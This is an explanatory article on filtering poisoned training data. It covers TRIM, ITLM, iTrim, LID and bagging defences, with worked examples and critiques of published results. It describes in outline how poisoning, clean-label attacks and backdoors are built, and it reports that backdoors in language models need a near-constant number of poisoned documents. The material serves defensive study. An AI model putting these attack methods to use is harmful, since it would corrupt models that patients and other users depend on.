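# Filtering poisoned training data: trimmed losses, local intrinsic dimensionality and models trained on subsets

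## What data poisoning is and what a filter can do about it

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model behaves as they want. Researchers built the first known attack in 2006, against software that learns to recognise computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world but list some cases. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter, and someone else submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal service to make it misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning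 after release from material that strangers could submit.

A filter removes suspect training examples or limits how much each can influence the model. It helps only a defender who runs the training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, treats outsourced training as a separate problem, because a dishonest contractor can poison the data after the customer has cleaned it.

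### Training, and the attacker's problem

To train a model is to choose its parameters so that its predictions fit the examples. Linear regression is the simplest case, and Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, use it for the first systematic study of poisoning in regression. Each example pairs a list of features x with a numerical response y. The model predicts f(x, θ) = w·x + b, where the parameters θ are the weights w and the constant b, and training picks the θ with the smallest loss:

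$$\mathcal{L}(D_{tr},\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The sum is the mean squared error (MSE) over the n training examples. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. If Ω adds up the absolute values of the weights, the method is LASSO; if it takes half the sum of their squares, it is ridge regression. An attacker exploits the squaring in the first term. An example twice as far from the fitted line adds four times as much loss, so a modest number of badly placed points can move the line far.

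The attacker can count on the learner to run this minimisation on whatever data it receives. That makes poisoning a problem with two levels (the literature writes "bilevel"):

$$\max_{D_p}\ W(D',\theta_p^\star)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_p^\star\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\theta)$$

On the inner level, at the right, the learner trains as usual on the clean examples D_tr and the poison D_p. On the outer level, the attacker chooses D_p to maximise W, the damage that the resulting model does on a separate clean set D′. The attacker can influence the model's parameters θ only through the learner's training.

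Jagielski and colleagues solve this by gradient ascent. They copy some real training points, push the copies' responses towards the opposite end of the permitted range, and train the model. They then work out how the parameters would shift if one of these poison points moved slightly, move that point in the direction that raises W, and retrain. They repeat this for each point in turn until W stops changing. For linear regression, the shift has an exact formula. The gradient of the loss is zero at the learner's optimum and must stay zero as the point moves, so the shift can be found by solving a system of linear equations. Neural networks have no such formula, so an attacker has to approximate the shift.

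### What the attacker wants

W depends on the attacker's goal. In an availability attack, which many papers call "indiscriminate", W is the model's error on inputs in general. A targeted attack changes predictions only on chosen inputs. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

Cinà and colleagues illustrate these attacks with a classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. An availability attack rotates the boundary between the two classes, so that the classifier mislabels stop signs in general as speed limits. A targeted attack leaves the boundary nearly unchanged but bends it around one particular stop sign. A classifier with a backdoor handles ordinary signs well but classifies any stop sign that carries the trigger, which might be a small patch, as a speed limit. Someone has to place the patch on the sign,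 so a backdoor attack requires control over some inputs at the time of use as well as over training data.

These differences matter to a defender. An availability attack shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, as Vassilev and colleagues note, though by then the training run is over and the model is perhaps in service. Targeted attacks and backdoors don't show up that way, because the attacker also tries to keep the model accurate on everything else. In the outer problem, the attacker minimises the loss on clean inputs plus the loss on the chosen or triggered inputs, with the latter scored against the labels the attacker wants. These attacks also need less poisoned data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) poses the harder, indiscriminate case as a question: how could someone with 1% of the training data cause a 10% increase in test error? Cinà and colleagues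 thought it was still unclear whether availability attacks could seriously harm deep networks in practical settings, since the attacks that worked required altering a large share of the training set.

### What the attacker can change and know

Some attackers can change only labels. Label flipping, the crudest method, puts wrong labels on genuine examples and may need a large share of the data to do general damage. Other attackers can change only features, because a human annotator or an antivirus engine assigns the labels. These clean-label attacks are harder to spot by eye. In one version, the attacker alters a picture of a speed-limit sign, too slightly for a person to notice, until a network represents it internally in nearly the same way as one chosen stop sign. The picture's label, "speed limit", is correct, but a model fine-tuned on it tends to give the stop sign that label too. In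 regression, the attacker may be able to set both the features and the response, which can take any value in its range.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. A black-box attacker knows little and may only be able to send queries. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between gray-box attacks, but these terms are used loosely. The "black-box" attacker of Jagielski and colleagues knows the features and the algorithm and lacks only the training data, for which it substitutes a similar data set. On their medical data, the substitution did not weaken the attack. The resulting error was 1.09 times that of the white-box attack under LASSO and 1.30 times under ridge. On house prices with ridge it was only 0.48 times, so the result doesn't hold everywhere. Still, keeping the training set secret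 looks like weak protection.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in use. Vassilev and colleagues include this knowledge in their definition of white-box, but many experiments don't. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the data, the features, the model and its objective but nothing about the defence, and the attack still gets past several defences. A good result against a white-box attack is therefore evidence that a filter withstands an adaptive attacker only if "white-box" includes knowledge of the filter.

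### Counting the poison

Let n be the number of clean examples, p the number of poisoned ones, and N = n + p the total. The poisoning rate is p/N, the poisoned share of the whole training set. The best-known guarantee for trimmed losses instead uses α = p/n, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. The two are related by p/N = α/(1 + α). (Jagielski and colleagues print n/N on the left of that formula, evidently by mistake.) For example, adding 250 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones gives a poisoning rate of 250/1,250 = 20% and α = 250/1,000 = 0.25. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the two ratios are almost equal.

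A defender has to decide how high a poisoning rate to plan for. Studies have rarely gone above 20%, on the grounds that an attacker in crowdsourcing or network monitoring controls only a small fraction of the participants. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues dispute this for data from sensors and industrial equipment. A few suppliers make most of these devices, which share the same flaws, so an attacker who can break into one can break into many with almost no extra effort.

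For language models, an attack's success may depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than the poisoning rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text, and found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same. The largest data set is about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the same number of poisoned documents makes up a share about 43 times lower. A defender could therefore be right that nobody controls 1% of the training data and still be vulnerable.

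### The Warfarin case

Warfarin is an anti-clotting drug, and the right dose varies widely between patients. A model trained on a public data set of 5,700 patients can predict the dose from demographic details, genetic variants and other medication. Jagielski and colleagues poisoned this data at a 20% rate with their strongest optimised attack and compared each patient's predicted dose before and after.

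| Share of patients whose dose changed by at least the amount shown | Ridge | LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.54% | 37.20% |
| 75% | 87.50% | 93.49% |
| 50% | 150.99% | 139.31% |
| 25% | 274.18% | 224.08% |
| 10% | 459.63% | 358.89% |

Under LASSO, the predicted dose changed by about 139% or more for half the patients. The paper's text describes that figure as an average, but its table lists it as the median. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, so a 139% change for someone on that dose is about 42 mg a week. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the median change was still 75%.

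The attack needed few records. The experiments drew 1,400 patients and used a third of them for training, so n was about 467, and p was about 117 at the 20% rate or 40 at the 8% rate. The experiments assumed a worst case in which the attacker knew everything about the model, no defence was in place, and nobody compared the predictions with sensible doses. The resulting errors show how much damage is possible when a model is fitted without protection. Errors this large would stand out on any clean test set, so a hospital with routine checks would probably catch this particular attack before it reached a patient.

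### What a filter can go on

Filtering depends on poisoned data being different from the rest. eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, an open textbook page, states that poison has to differ or it would have no influence on the model. But the difference may not be one that a given test measures.

Standard robust regression methods can fail against poisoned data. Huber regression counts large residuals (the gaps between predicted and actual responses) linearly instead of squaring them, while RANSAC fits the model to random samples of the data and rejects a fit that leaves too many outliers. Both suit random noise, whose errors partly cancel, but an attacker can choose points that all pull the model in the same direction and are close enough to the clean data to pass as clean. On house prices with ridge regression, the attack of Jagielski and colleagues multiplied the mean squared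 error by 60. RANSAC reduced it to 4.66 times the clean model's error, while Huber regression made it 3.28 times worse than no defence. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to "inliers", poisoned points with a distribution like that of the training data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out, however, that these attacks push values to the edge of the permitted range, where a defence that rejects extremes can catch them.

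To filter out points that an attacker has chosen, a defender has to assume something about what the attacker cannot avoid. With trimmed loss, the basis of the TRIM algorithm, the assumption is that the model fits poisoned points badly. The defender trains the model, keeps the examples with the smallest losses, trains again on those, and repeats. Deciding how many to keep requires an estimate of p, the poisoned fraction. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows this fraction, and they warn that a wrong estimate can harm the model even when the data is clean.

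Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) scores each point by its position among the others rather than by how well the model fits it. It measures how fast the number of neighbours grows as the distance from the point increases. The defender assumes that poison sits in an unusual neighbourhood, because the attacker had to put it where it would have leverage rather than where it would occur naturally. The defender then drops points with unusual scores or gives them less weight. This requires choosing a measure of distance and the number k of nearest neighbours to use in the estimate, and both choices can affect the result. For example, the altered speed-limit sign described above looks ordinary when the distance is measured between pixels, but it lies next to a stop sign in the network's internal representation.

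Bagging doesn't test individual examples and assumes only that few of them are poisoned. The defender trains T models, each on m examples drawn from the data, and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned example can affect only the models that had it in their subset. If the subsets don't overlap, ten poisoned examples can affect at most ten models, however they were built, so they can't change the result of a vote won by a wide enough margin. Some versions turn this into a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change unless more than a stated number of training examples change. The defender has to run training T times instead of once, and each model learns from much less data than a single model would have had.

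## Training only on the examples with the lowest loss

Suppose a defender knows that p of the N training examples are poisoned, but not which ones. Someone who had the right model could find the poison by looking for the examples that the model fits worst. Someone who had the clean examples could train the right model. The defender has neither and must look for both at once. Jagielski and colleagues write this as a single minimisation, the trimmed-loss problem:

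$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\ \mathcal{L}(D^{I},\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I\subset\{1,\dots,N\},\ |I|=n$$

Here I is a list of n examples and D^I is the data on that list. The defender chooses the parameters θ and the list I together to minimize the loss on the n listed examples, and the other p examples don't influence the model. Some poisoned examples may still end up on the list. Jagielski and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a poisoned example gets in only if it lies close to the fitted model, where it can't pull the model far.

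### Least trimmed squares and the cost of an exact answer

Peter Rousseeuw proposed the linear version, least trimmed squares, in 1984 to protect against outliers. Zuo (2022), in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*, defines it as minimising the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, where h is at least half the number of observations. The trimmed-loss problem for regression sets h = n and adds the usual penalty on large weights. According to *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009), least trimmed squares has a high breakdown point, which means a large share of the data can be bad before the estimate becomes arbitrarily wrong. Its drawback is that it discards a fixed number of observations even when they are good.

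The obvious exact method, which *BSA* (2010) describes, is to fit a separate regression to every subset of the chosen size and keep the best. In the Warfarin experiment at a 20% poisoning rate, there are more than 10^125 ways to choose 467 of the 584 examples. More efficient searches exist, but the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that stays fast on every large instance.

Exact solvers have improved. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (Meng, Gómez and Mazumder, 2026) reports that earlier solvers could handle only about 100 observations and 10 features. On synthetic data with 5,000 observations and 20 features, the paper's solver finds a solution in one minute and proves that it is within 1% of the optimum. It solves a variant of the problem that adds a fixed penalty for each dropped observation instead of fixing how many to drop. But its worst-case running time grows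 exponentially with the number of features, and the Warfarin data has 167 features when each category has its own column.

Most people therefore use fast approximate methods. Meng and colleagues warn that these can stop far from the best solution, which is the only one for which the attractive statistical properties of least trimmed squares hold. TRIM has the same weakness.

### How TRIM works

TRIM is the approximate method that Jagielski and colleagues propose for poisoned regression data. It takes the N examples and the number p as inputs. Since it can't choose the model and the subset together, it alternates between them:

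1. Pick n = N − p examples at random.
2. Fit the regression to them.
3. Compute the residual of each of the N examples under the current model, and keep the n examples with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit the regression to those n examples and record the loss.
5. If the loss is the same as in the previous round, stop and return the model. Otherwise go back to step 3.

Step 3 covers all N examples in every round, so an example that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next. A filter that deletes outliers once, before training, cannot restore examples it removed by mistake.

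The loop always ends. Keeping the n smallest residuals gives the lowest loss that any n examples could have under the current model, and refitting then gives the lowest loss that any model could have on those examples. Neither step can raise the loss, and there are only finitely many subsets, so the loss must eventually stop falling. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, this took at most a few dozen rounds.

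### An example with one poisoned point

Suppose a model has one parameter, y = θx, and four clean training points, (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). An attacker adds a fifth point, (4,0). The least-squares fit is θ = Σxy/Σx². Using all five points for the first fit, instead of a random four, keeps the arithmetic simple and gives θ = 30/46 ≈ 0.652.

| Point | Size of residual at θ = 0.652 | Size of residual at θ = 1 |
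|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.35 | 0 |
| (2,2) | 0.70 | 0 |
| (3,3) | 1.04 | 0 |
| (4,4) | 1.39 | 0 |
| (4,0), poisoned | 2.61 | 4 |

The poisoned point has the largest residual, so the algorithm drops it. Refitting to the other four gives θ = 30/30 = 1, the true slope. The next round keeps the same four points, the loss stays at 0, and the algorithm stops.

The full TRIM algorithm starts from four random points. In this example, four of the five possible draws lead to θ = 1. The fifth leaves out (4,4) and fits the other three clean points together with the poison, which gives θ = 14/30 = 0.467. At that slope, the residual is 1.87 for the poisoned point and 2.13 for (4,4), so TRIM leaves out (4,4) again. The loss doesn't change, and the algorithm returns a slope that is worse than the 0.652 from no defence.

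This is a local minimum, because changing only the subset or only the model can't lower the trimmed loss, although changing both could. A sensible precaution is to run TRIM from several random starts and keep the model with the lowest trimmed loss. That would work here, because the good starts end with a loss of 0 and the bad one doesn't.

### The guarantee

Jagielski and colleagues give a short proof of a bound that holds however the attacker chooses the poison, provided that α = p/n is below 1. Let θ̂ be the model in the best solution of the trimmed-loss problem, Î the set of examples that solution keeps, and θ* the model that training on the clean data alone would give.

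The set Î has n examples, and at most p = αn of them are poisoned, so at least (1−α)n are clean. Let D′ be a set of (1−α)n clean examples from Î.

The full clean data set also has n examples, so the clean data paired with θ* is one of the candidates in the minimisation. The best candidate can't have a higher loss than this one:

$$\mathcal{L}(D^{\hat I},\hat\theta)\le\mathcal{L}(D_{tr},\theta^\star)$$

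Squared errors and the penalty are never negative. The squared errors on D′ therefore add up to no more than those on the whole of Î, which in turn add up to no more than n times the clean loss on the right. Dividing by the (1−α)n examples in D′ gives

$$\mathrm{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}(D_{tr},\theta^\star)$$

At α = 0.2 the factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25, which is the figure the paper quotes. At a poisoning rate of 20%, α is 0.25, so the factor is 1/0.75 = 1.33, not 1.25.

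| Poisoning rate p/N | α = p/n | Largest error on D′, relative to the clean loss | Share of clean examples in D′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.042 | 1.04 | 96% |
| 8% | 0.087 | 1.10 | 91% |
| 12% | 0.136 | 1.16 | 86% |
| 16% | 0.190 | 1.24 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.250 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 40% | 0.667 | 3.00 | 33% |

The theorem guarantees less than these figures suggest, because it applies to the global minimum, which TRIM may not reach. In the five-point example, the clean loss is 0, so the bound implies a perfect fit to at least three clean points, but the model from the unlucky start fits none of them exactly.

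The bound also covers only some of the clean data. With 1,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones, it limits the error on 750 clean examples but not on the other 250. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on D′ should be close to the error on all the clean data when α is small, because both come from the same distribution. That would be right if D′ were a random sample, but the kept set consists of the examples with the smallest residuals, so any clean examples outside it are ones that the model fits badly. If these mostly belong to one group, such as patients with a rare genetic variant, the model could be dangerously wrong for that group without violating the bound.

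The bound is also weaker for ridge regression and LASSO, because the clean loss on the right-hand side includes the penalty on large weights. The error itself could therefore grow by more than the factor in the table, though Jagielski and colleagues know of no attack that exploits this.

### What the 2018 experiments found

In their experiments, TRIM did much better than the bound requires. They used three data sets, which were the Warfarin data, 1,460 house sales, and loans from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club, where the model predicts the interest rate. They took 1,400 records from each and poisoned them at rates from 4% to 20% with the strongest optimised attack they had found for that data and model. They report that TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of the clean model's for both ridge and LASSO, though they claim this for all cases in one place and for most experiments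 in another. On house prices with LASSO, the error was 6.42% lower than the clean model's, perhaps because some genuine sales were outliers too.

Besides Huber regression and RANSAC, they compared TRIM with Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defence from computer security that tests each training example by its effect on accuracy. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, designed RONI for an attack in which a spammer sends emails containing a whole dictionary, so that the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. To test one email, the defender draws a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50, trains the filter with and without the email, and counts the change in validation errors. The defender does this five times and rejects the email if it does too much harm on average.

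In a preliminary trial, RONI caught every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, compared with 4.4 for the most harmful ordinary spam message. RONI failed against attack emails aimed at a single future message, because their harm can't be measured on a validation set that lacks that message. It is also poorly suited to regression, because one point among hundreds has little effect by itself and the validation set may contain poison.

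The results for ridge regression on house prices show how far apart the defences were:

| Defence | Error relative to the clean model | Average running time on house prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – |
| Huber regression | 198 | 7.86 s |
| RONI | 71 | 15.69 s |
| RANSAC | 4.66 | 0.33 s |
| TRIM | about 1 | 0.02 s |

These figures are impressive, but the test suited TRIM. It takes p as an input, and the paper reports no trial with a wrong value. RANSAC had similar help, since the experimenters accepted a RANSAC fit only if it left fewer outliers than there were poisoned points.

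The attack also produced the kind of poison that TRIM is good at finding. Jagielski and colleagues show mathematically that their gradient method always moves a poisoned point's response further from the line that fits the clean data. Such a point has a large residual once TRIM's model is close to that line. An attacker who knew about TRIM would have a reason to stop moving the point sooner. The 1% figure is best taken as the original claim for TRIM, which later re-tests and stealthier attacks have qualified.

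### From regression to neural networks

Trimming by loss looks less promising for a neural network. A large network can eventually fit nearly every training example, including those with wrong labels, and by then the poison has a low loss too. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, avoid this problem by looking at the losses early in training. They tracked a network's accuracy on clean and bad training examples after each pass through the data, for random wrong labels, systematic wrong labels, images from an unwanted source and a backdoor. In all four cases, the network was more accurate on the clean examples than on the bad ones in the early passes.

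Their algorithm, iterative trimmed loss minimization (ITLM), repeats the same two steps as TRIM. It can start from a model trained on all the data, as the five-point example did. In each round it keeps a fixed share of the examples with the lowest current loss and trains on them by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each based on a random batch of examples.

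For networks, Shen and Sanghavi add two precautions. They restart from random parameters in every round, which makes it harder to get stuck in a bad local minimum. For photographs, they also cut the early rounds short, before the network has had time to fit the bad examples. A typical run had four short rounds followed by four of full length. (Readers of the paper should note that its α is the share of examples to keep and its n counts all the examples, clean and bad.)

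### What the theory of ITLM assumes

Shen and Sanghavi prove that ITLM converges for generalised linear models, in which the output depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. This class includes linear regression but not a network that learns its own features. Let θ_t be the parameters after round t and σ the size of the random noise in the outputs. With θ* now standing for the true parameters, their result for linear models has the form

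$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^\star\|\le\kappa_t\,\|\theta_t-\theta^\star\|+\text{terms proportional to }\sigma$$

The factor κ_t depends on how many bad examples remained after the last trim. If the bad outputs are arbitrary, κ_t is at most 1/2, so without noise the distance to the truth at least halves in every round and falls below a thousandth of its starting value after ten. If the bad outputs are random, κ_t shrinks as the model improves, because trimming with a better model leaves fewer bad examples, and convergence speeds up.

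With noise, ITLM stops at some distance from the truth, and more data doesn't close the gap. Shen and Sanghavi confirmed this in simulations with 100 features. When the noise was large, a model trained only on the clean examples kept improving as the data grew, while ITLM levelled off. When the noise was small, the two stayed close except on very large samples.

The theorem requires the defender to keep a smaller share of the data than is clean, and the clean share must exceed a threshold for which the paper gives no number. It also assumes that only the outputs are corrupted and that any large enough subset of the examples determines all the parameters well. An attacker who controls the features can break the last assumption.

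If the poison in the five-point example moves from (4,0) to (40,0), the fit to all five points becomes θ = 30/1,630 = 0.018. The poisoned point then has a residual of 0.74, the smallest of the five, so the algorithm keeps it and drops (4,4). It refits to get θ = 0.009 and stays there. The best solution is still θ = 1, but a random start reaches it only by leaving out the poison. Jagielski and colleagues confine every feature to the range of the training data, which rules out a point this extreme. They found that the most effective poison within that range lies near the corners.

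### Results on wrong labels, mixed data and backdoors

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Shen and Sanghavi gave some of the images wrong labels, either at random or systematically, so that all the mislabelled images of one class received the same wrong label. They set ITLM to keep a percentage of the training images five points below the percentage that were correctly labelled. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

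| Labels | Clean share | Training on everything | ITLM | Training on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic errors | 60% | 62.03% | 81.01% | 90.14% |
| Systematic errors | 80% | 80.17% | 89.34% | 91.33% |
| Systematic errors | 90% | 86.63% | 90.00% | 91.74% |
| Random errors | 30% | 49.58% | 64.74% | 85.78% |
| Random errors | 50% | 64.74% | 82.51% | 89.26% |
| Random errors | 90% | 86.13% | 90.33% | 91.74% |

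Systematic errors resemble a label-flipping attack more closely than random errors do, because they all push the classifier in the same direction. ITLM recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy when 40% of the labels were systematically wrong, and about the same proportion of a much smaller loss when 10% were. Two other methods did slightly better than ITLM when 40% of the labels were randomly wrong, but they needed 1,000 and 5,000 previously checked examples, while ITLM needs none.

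Repeating the trim was worth the extra training when the errors were systematic. On a small sample of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with systematic errors in 40% of the labels, training on all the examples gave 66.69% accuracy, one round of trimming gave 74.29%, and five rounds gave 84.98%. For random errors on the same data, the benefit was small and disappeared when at least 70% of the labels were right.

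The second set of experiments used no labels. Shen and Sanghavi trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The training data mixed handwritten digits with pictures of clothing, and the aim was to generate only digits. ITLM used the discriminator's loss on each training image to decide which to keep. When 70% of the images were digits, the share of digits in the kept set rose to 97% after five rounds. With a mixture of 70% faces and 30% other photographs, the share of faces reached 94%, despite a fall from 87% to 82% between the third and fourth rounds.

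With 60% digits and 40% clothing, ITLM was wrongly filtering out the digits and keeping the clothing by the fifth round. The examples kept in each round are used to train the model that selects the next set, so an early mistake can grow even when most of the data is clean.

The backdoor experiments used CIFAR-10 images from one class, stamped with a small mark and labelled as another class. The marked images made up 5% of the target class, or about 250 in a training set of 50,000. Ordinary training produced models that were about 90% accurate on clean images but assigned 96% to 98% of marked test images to the attacker's class. Iterative trimmed loss minimization (ITLM), set to keep the 98% of examples with the lowest loss, reduced that to between 0.1% and 1.3% across four pairs of classes. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about half a percentage point. A 2% trim removes about 1,000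 images, so the filter could discard about 750 clean images and still remove every poisoned one.

Shen and Sanghavi report that the defence performs poorly without the short early rounds. It works only while the network has learned the ordinary images but not yet the trigger. They leave open why networks tend to learn clean examples first, and when this would not happen. They also did not test an attacker who knew about ITLM. The obvious approach for such an attacker would be to use a trigger that the network learns quickly.

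## Setting the trim, and the poison it misses

A defender who uses TRIM or ITLM has to decide which examples to fit first and how many to drop, without knowing how many are poisoned.

### Guessing the poisoning rate

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, measured how a wrong guess of the poisoning rate affects a model's error. They added 4% poison to the three data sets from the 2018 TRIM experiments and ran TRIM on each with assumed rates of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%. They then trained models on the examples TRIM kept and measured the error on separate test data. The error was lowest at an assumed rate of 4%. At lower rates, some poison stayed in the data and skewed the models. At higher rates, TRIM dropped genuine examples along with the poison, so the models learned from data that no longer resembled the test data.

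The poison came from an attack called Flip, which requires only a sample of similar data and no knowledge of the model. The attacker picks records whose responses lie near one end of the permitted range, leaves their features alone and moves each response to the opposite end. On the Warfarin data, adding 2% poisoned records raised the mean absolute error from 8.49 to 11.07 (the median over seven kinds of model). The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the right one fell by about 21%. The data set has 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the records on average, so a single dishonest contributor could do roughly this much harm.

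Anyone setting up TRIM from a published description should check which ratio it uses. Müller and colleagues keep N/(1 + ε̂) of the N training examples, where ε̂ is the assumed rate. This is correct only if ε̂ is α, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. With 1,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones, setting ε̂ to α = 0.25 keeps 1,000 examples. Setting it to the poisoning rate (the poisoned share of all examples, 0.20) keeps about 1,042, so at least 40 of those kept must be poisoned.

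The defender can't reliably choose the assumed poisoning rate by comparing results on held-out data, the usual way to choose such a setting, because that data may contain poison too. Müller and colleagues' method, iTrim, uses the training loss instead. It runs TRIM with increasing assumed rates and records the loss on the examples kept each time. While poison remains, dropping more examples reduces the loss sharply. Once the poison is gone, the loss falls only slightly, so a graph of the loss has a kink at the true rate. iTrim picks the first assumed rate at which the loss differs by less than 0.001 from the loss at the previous rate, with all features and responses scaled to run from 0 to 1. Thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.05 worked about equally well.

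They compared TRIM and iTrim on 26 data sets at poisoning rates from 0 to 10%. To imitate a cautious defender, they gave TRIM an assumed rate of 14% and iTrim a maximum of 14%. iTrim did better throughout, especially when the true rate was far below 14%. On the Warfarin data with 2% poison, iTrim lowered the median error to 8.51, almost the error on clean data, and a run took 1.6 minutes on average.

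These results depend on Flip's poison being very far from the clean data. With a maximum of 14% and six runs, each step drops about 2.7% of the examples. Dropping them lowers the mean squared error by 0.001 only if their squared residuals average about 0.04, or residuals of about a fifth of the response range. An attacker who places the poison closer than that may leave no kink that iTrim can find. The rule as printed also picks the value one step past the kink, so it drops about 2.7% of the data even when all of it is clean. A finer series of rates would reduce this waste, but each step would change the loss by less, so the defender would have to lower the threshold. A more recent defence, BayesClean, needs no assumed rate.

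### Where the loop starts

A defender who knows the exact poisoning rate can still end up with the wrong model. In the earlier example, the model is y = θx and the clean points are (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). If the attacker adds two poisoned points at (4,0) instead of one, the fit to all six points is θ = 30/62 ≈ 0.484.

| Point | Size of residual at θ = 0.484 | Size of residual at θ = 0.467 |
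|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| (2,2) | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| (3,3) | 1.55 | 1.60 |
| (4,4) | 2.06 | 2.13 |
| (4,0), poisoned, twice | 1.94 | 1.87 |

The defender trims two points, which is the correct number. The clean point (4,4) has the largest residual, so it is trimmed along with one of the two poisoned points. Refitting to the remaining four gives θ = 14/30 ≈ 0.467. The same four points have the smallest residuals at that slope, so the loop stops, with squared residuals that add up to 7.47. At θ = 1, the four smallest squared residuals would add up to 0. Starting from the full fit led to the right answer with one poisoned point, but the second pulls that fit down so far that a clean point has a larger residual than either poisoned one.

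Trying several random starts helps in an example this small. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six points. Seven lead to θ = 1, three to θ = 0.467, and five to θ = 0.135, where both poisoned points stay in and the squared residuals add up to 4.32. A single random start therefore fails slightly more than half the time, but five independent starts all fail only about 4% of the time.

Restarts help much less on a large data set. In the Warfarin experiment at a 20% poisoning rate, a random start has 467 of the 584 examples, about 94 of them poisoned. Samples this large are so similar to the whole data set that the first model hardly varies between starts. Fitting the first model to a very small sample gives more variety and a better chance of avoiding the poison altogether. An ordinary regression with 20 features and a constant needs 21 points, and at a 20% poisoning rate about one random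 draw in 108 contains no poison, so a few hundred starts would probably include a clean one. With the 167 features of the Warfarin data, the chance of a clean draw is less than one in 10^16. A defender would then do better to collect some examples from a trusted source and fit the first model to those.

The 2018 experiments avoided the problem by accident. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, could not reproduce TRIM's published performance and looked at its code. The code puts the poisoned rows below the clean ones and starts TRIM from the first n rows, which are exactly the clean data it is supposed to find.

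Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows and ran TRIM again on five data sets. They used two versions of the optimised attack from 2018. One starts by moving each poisoned response to the far end of its range, and the other starts from a milder reversal. The table compares TRIM's average error with that of undefended ridge regression.

| Data set | Features | Extreme start | Milder start |
|---|---|---|---|
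| House prices | 274 | −38.13% | −70.43% |
| Loans | 88 | −1.59% | −0.72% |
| Radio transmitters | 111 | +31.76% | +6.83% |
| Electrical grid | 12 | −6.74% | −0.97% |
| Computer performance | 6 | −86.24% | −61.96% |

TRIM reduced the error on four of the data sets, but only slightly on two of them. On the radio data, where a model rates how likely each transmitter in a simulated network is to be hostile, TRIM was worse than no defence. Weerasinghe and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but anyone can check the row order in the code. The original claim that TRIM stays within 1% of the clean model's error applies to a defender who starts from the clean data and so doesn't need TRIM.

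### Genuine examples lost to the trim

Genuine examples can also have a high loss, because they are hard or because there are too few others like them.

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 30 mg for most patients but 15 mg for the 5% who have a rare gene variant. The model has one weight for the variant, and the penalty on large weights keeps its prediction for these patients at, say, 17 mg. If the other patients fit more closely than that, a trim of 5% drops everyone with the variant. The penalty then reduces the weight to zero, because no remaining patient has the variant, and the model predicts 30 mg for patients who should get 15. The loss on the remaining patients is very low. Restarting the loop from other points won't help, because this solution has the lowest possible trimmed loss.

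Average error can hide such a failure. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that, without an attack, every defence they tested did about as well as ordinary ridge regression. They suggest that linear regression data is so repetitive that losing part of it hardly matters. But if TRIM received the true number of clean examples, as its algorithm requires, it had nothing to drop, so its result is little evidence of how unnecessary trimming affects error. The rise in error that Müller and colleagues saw at high assumed rates is better evidence.

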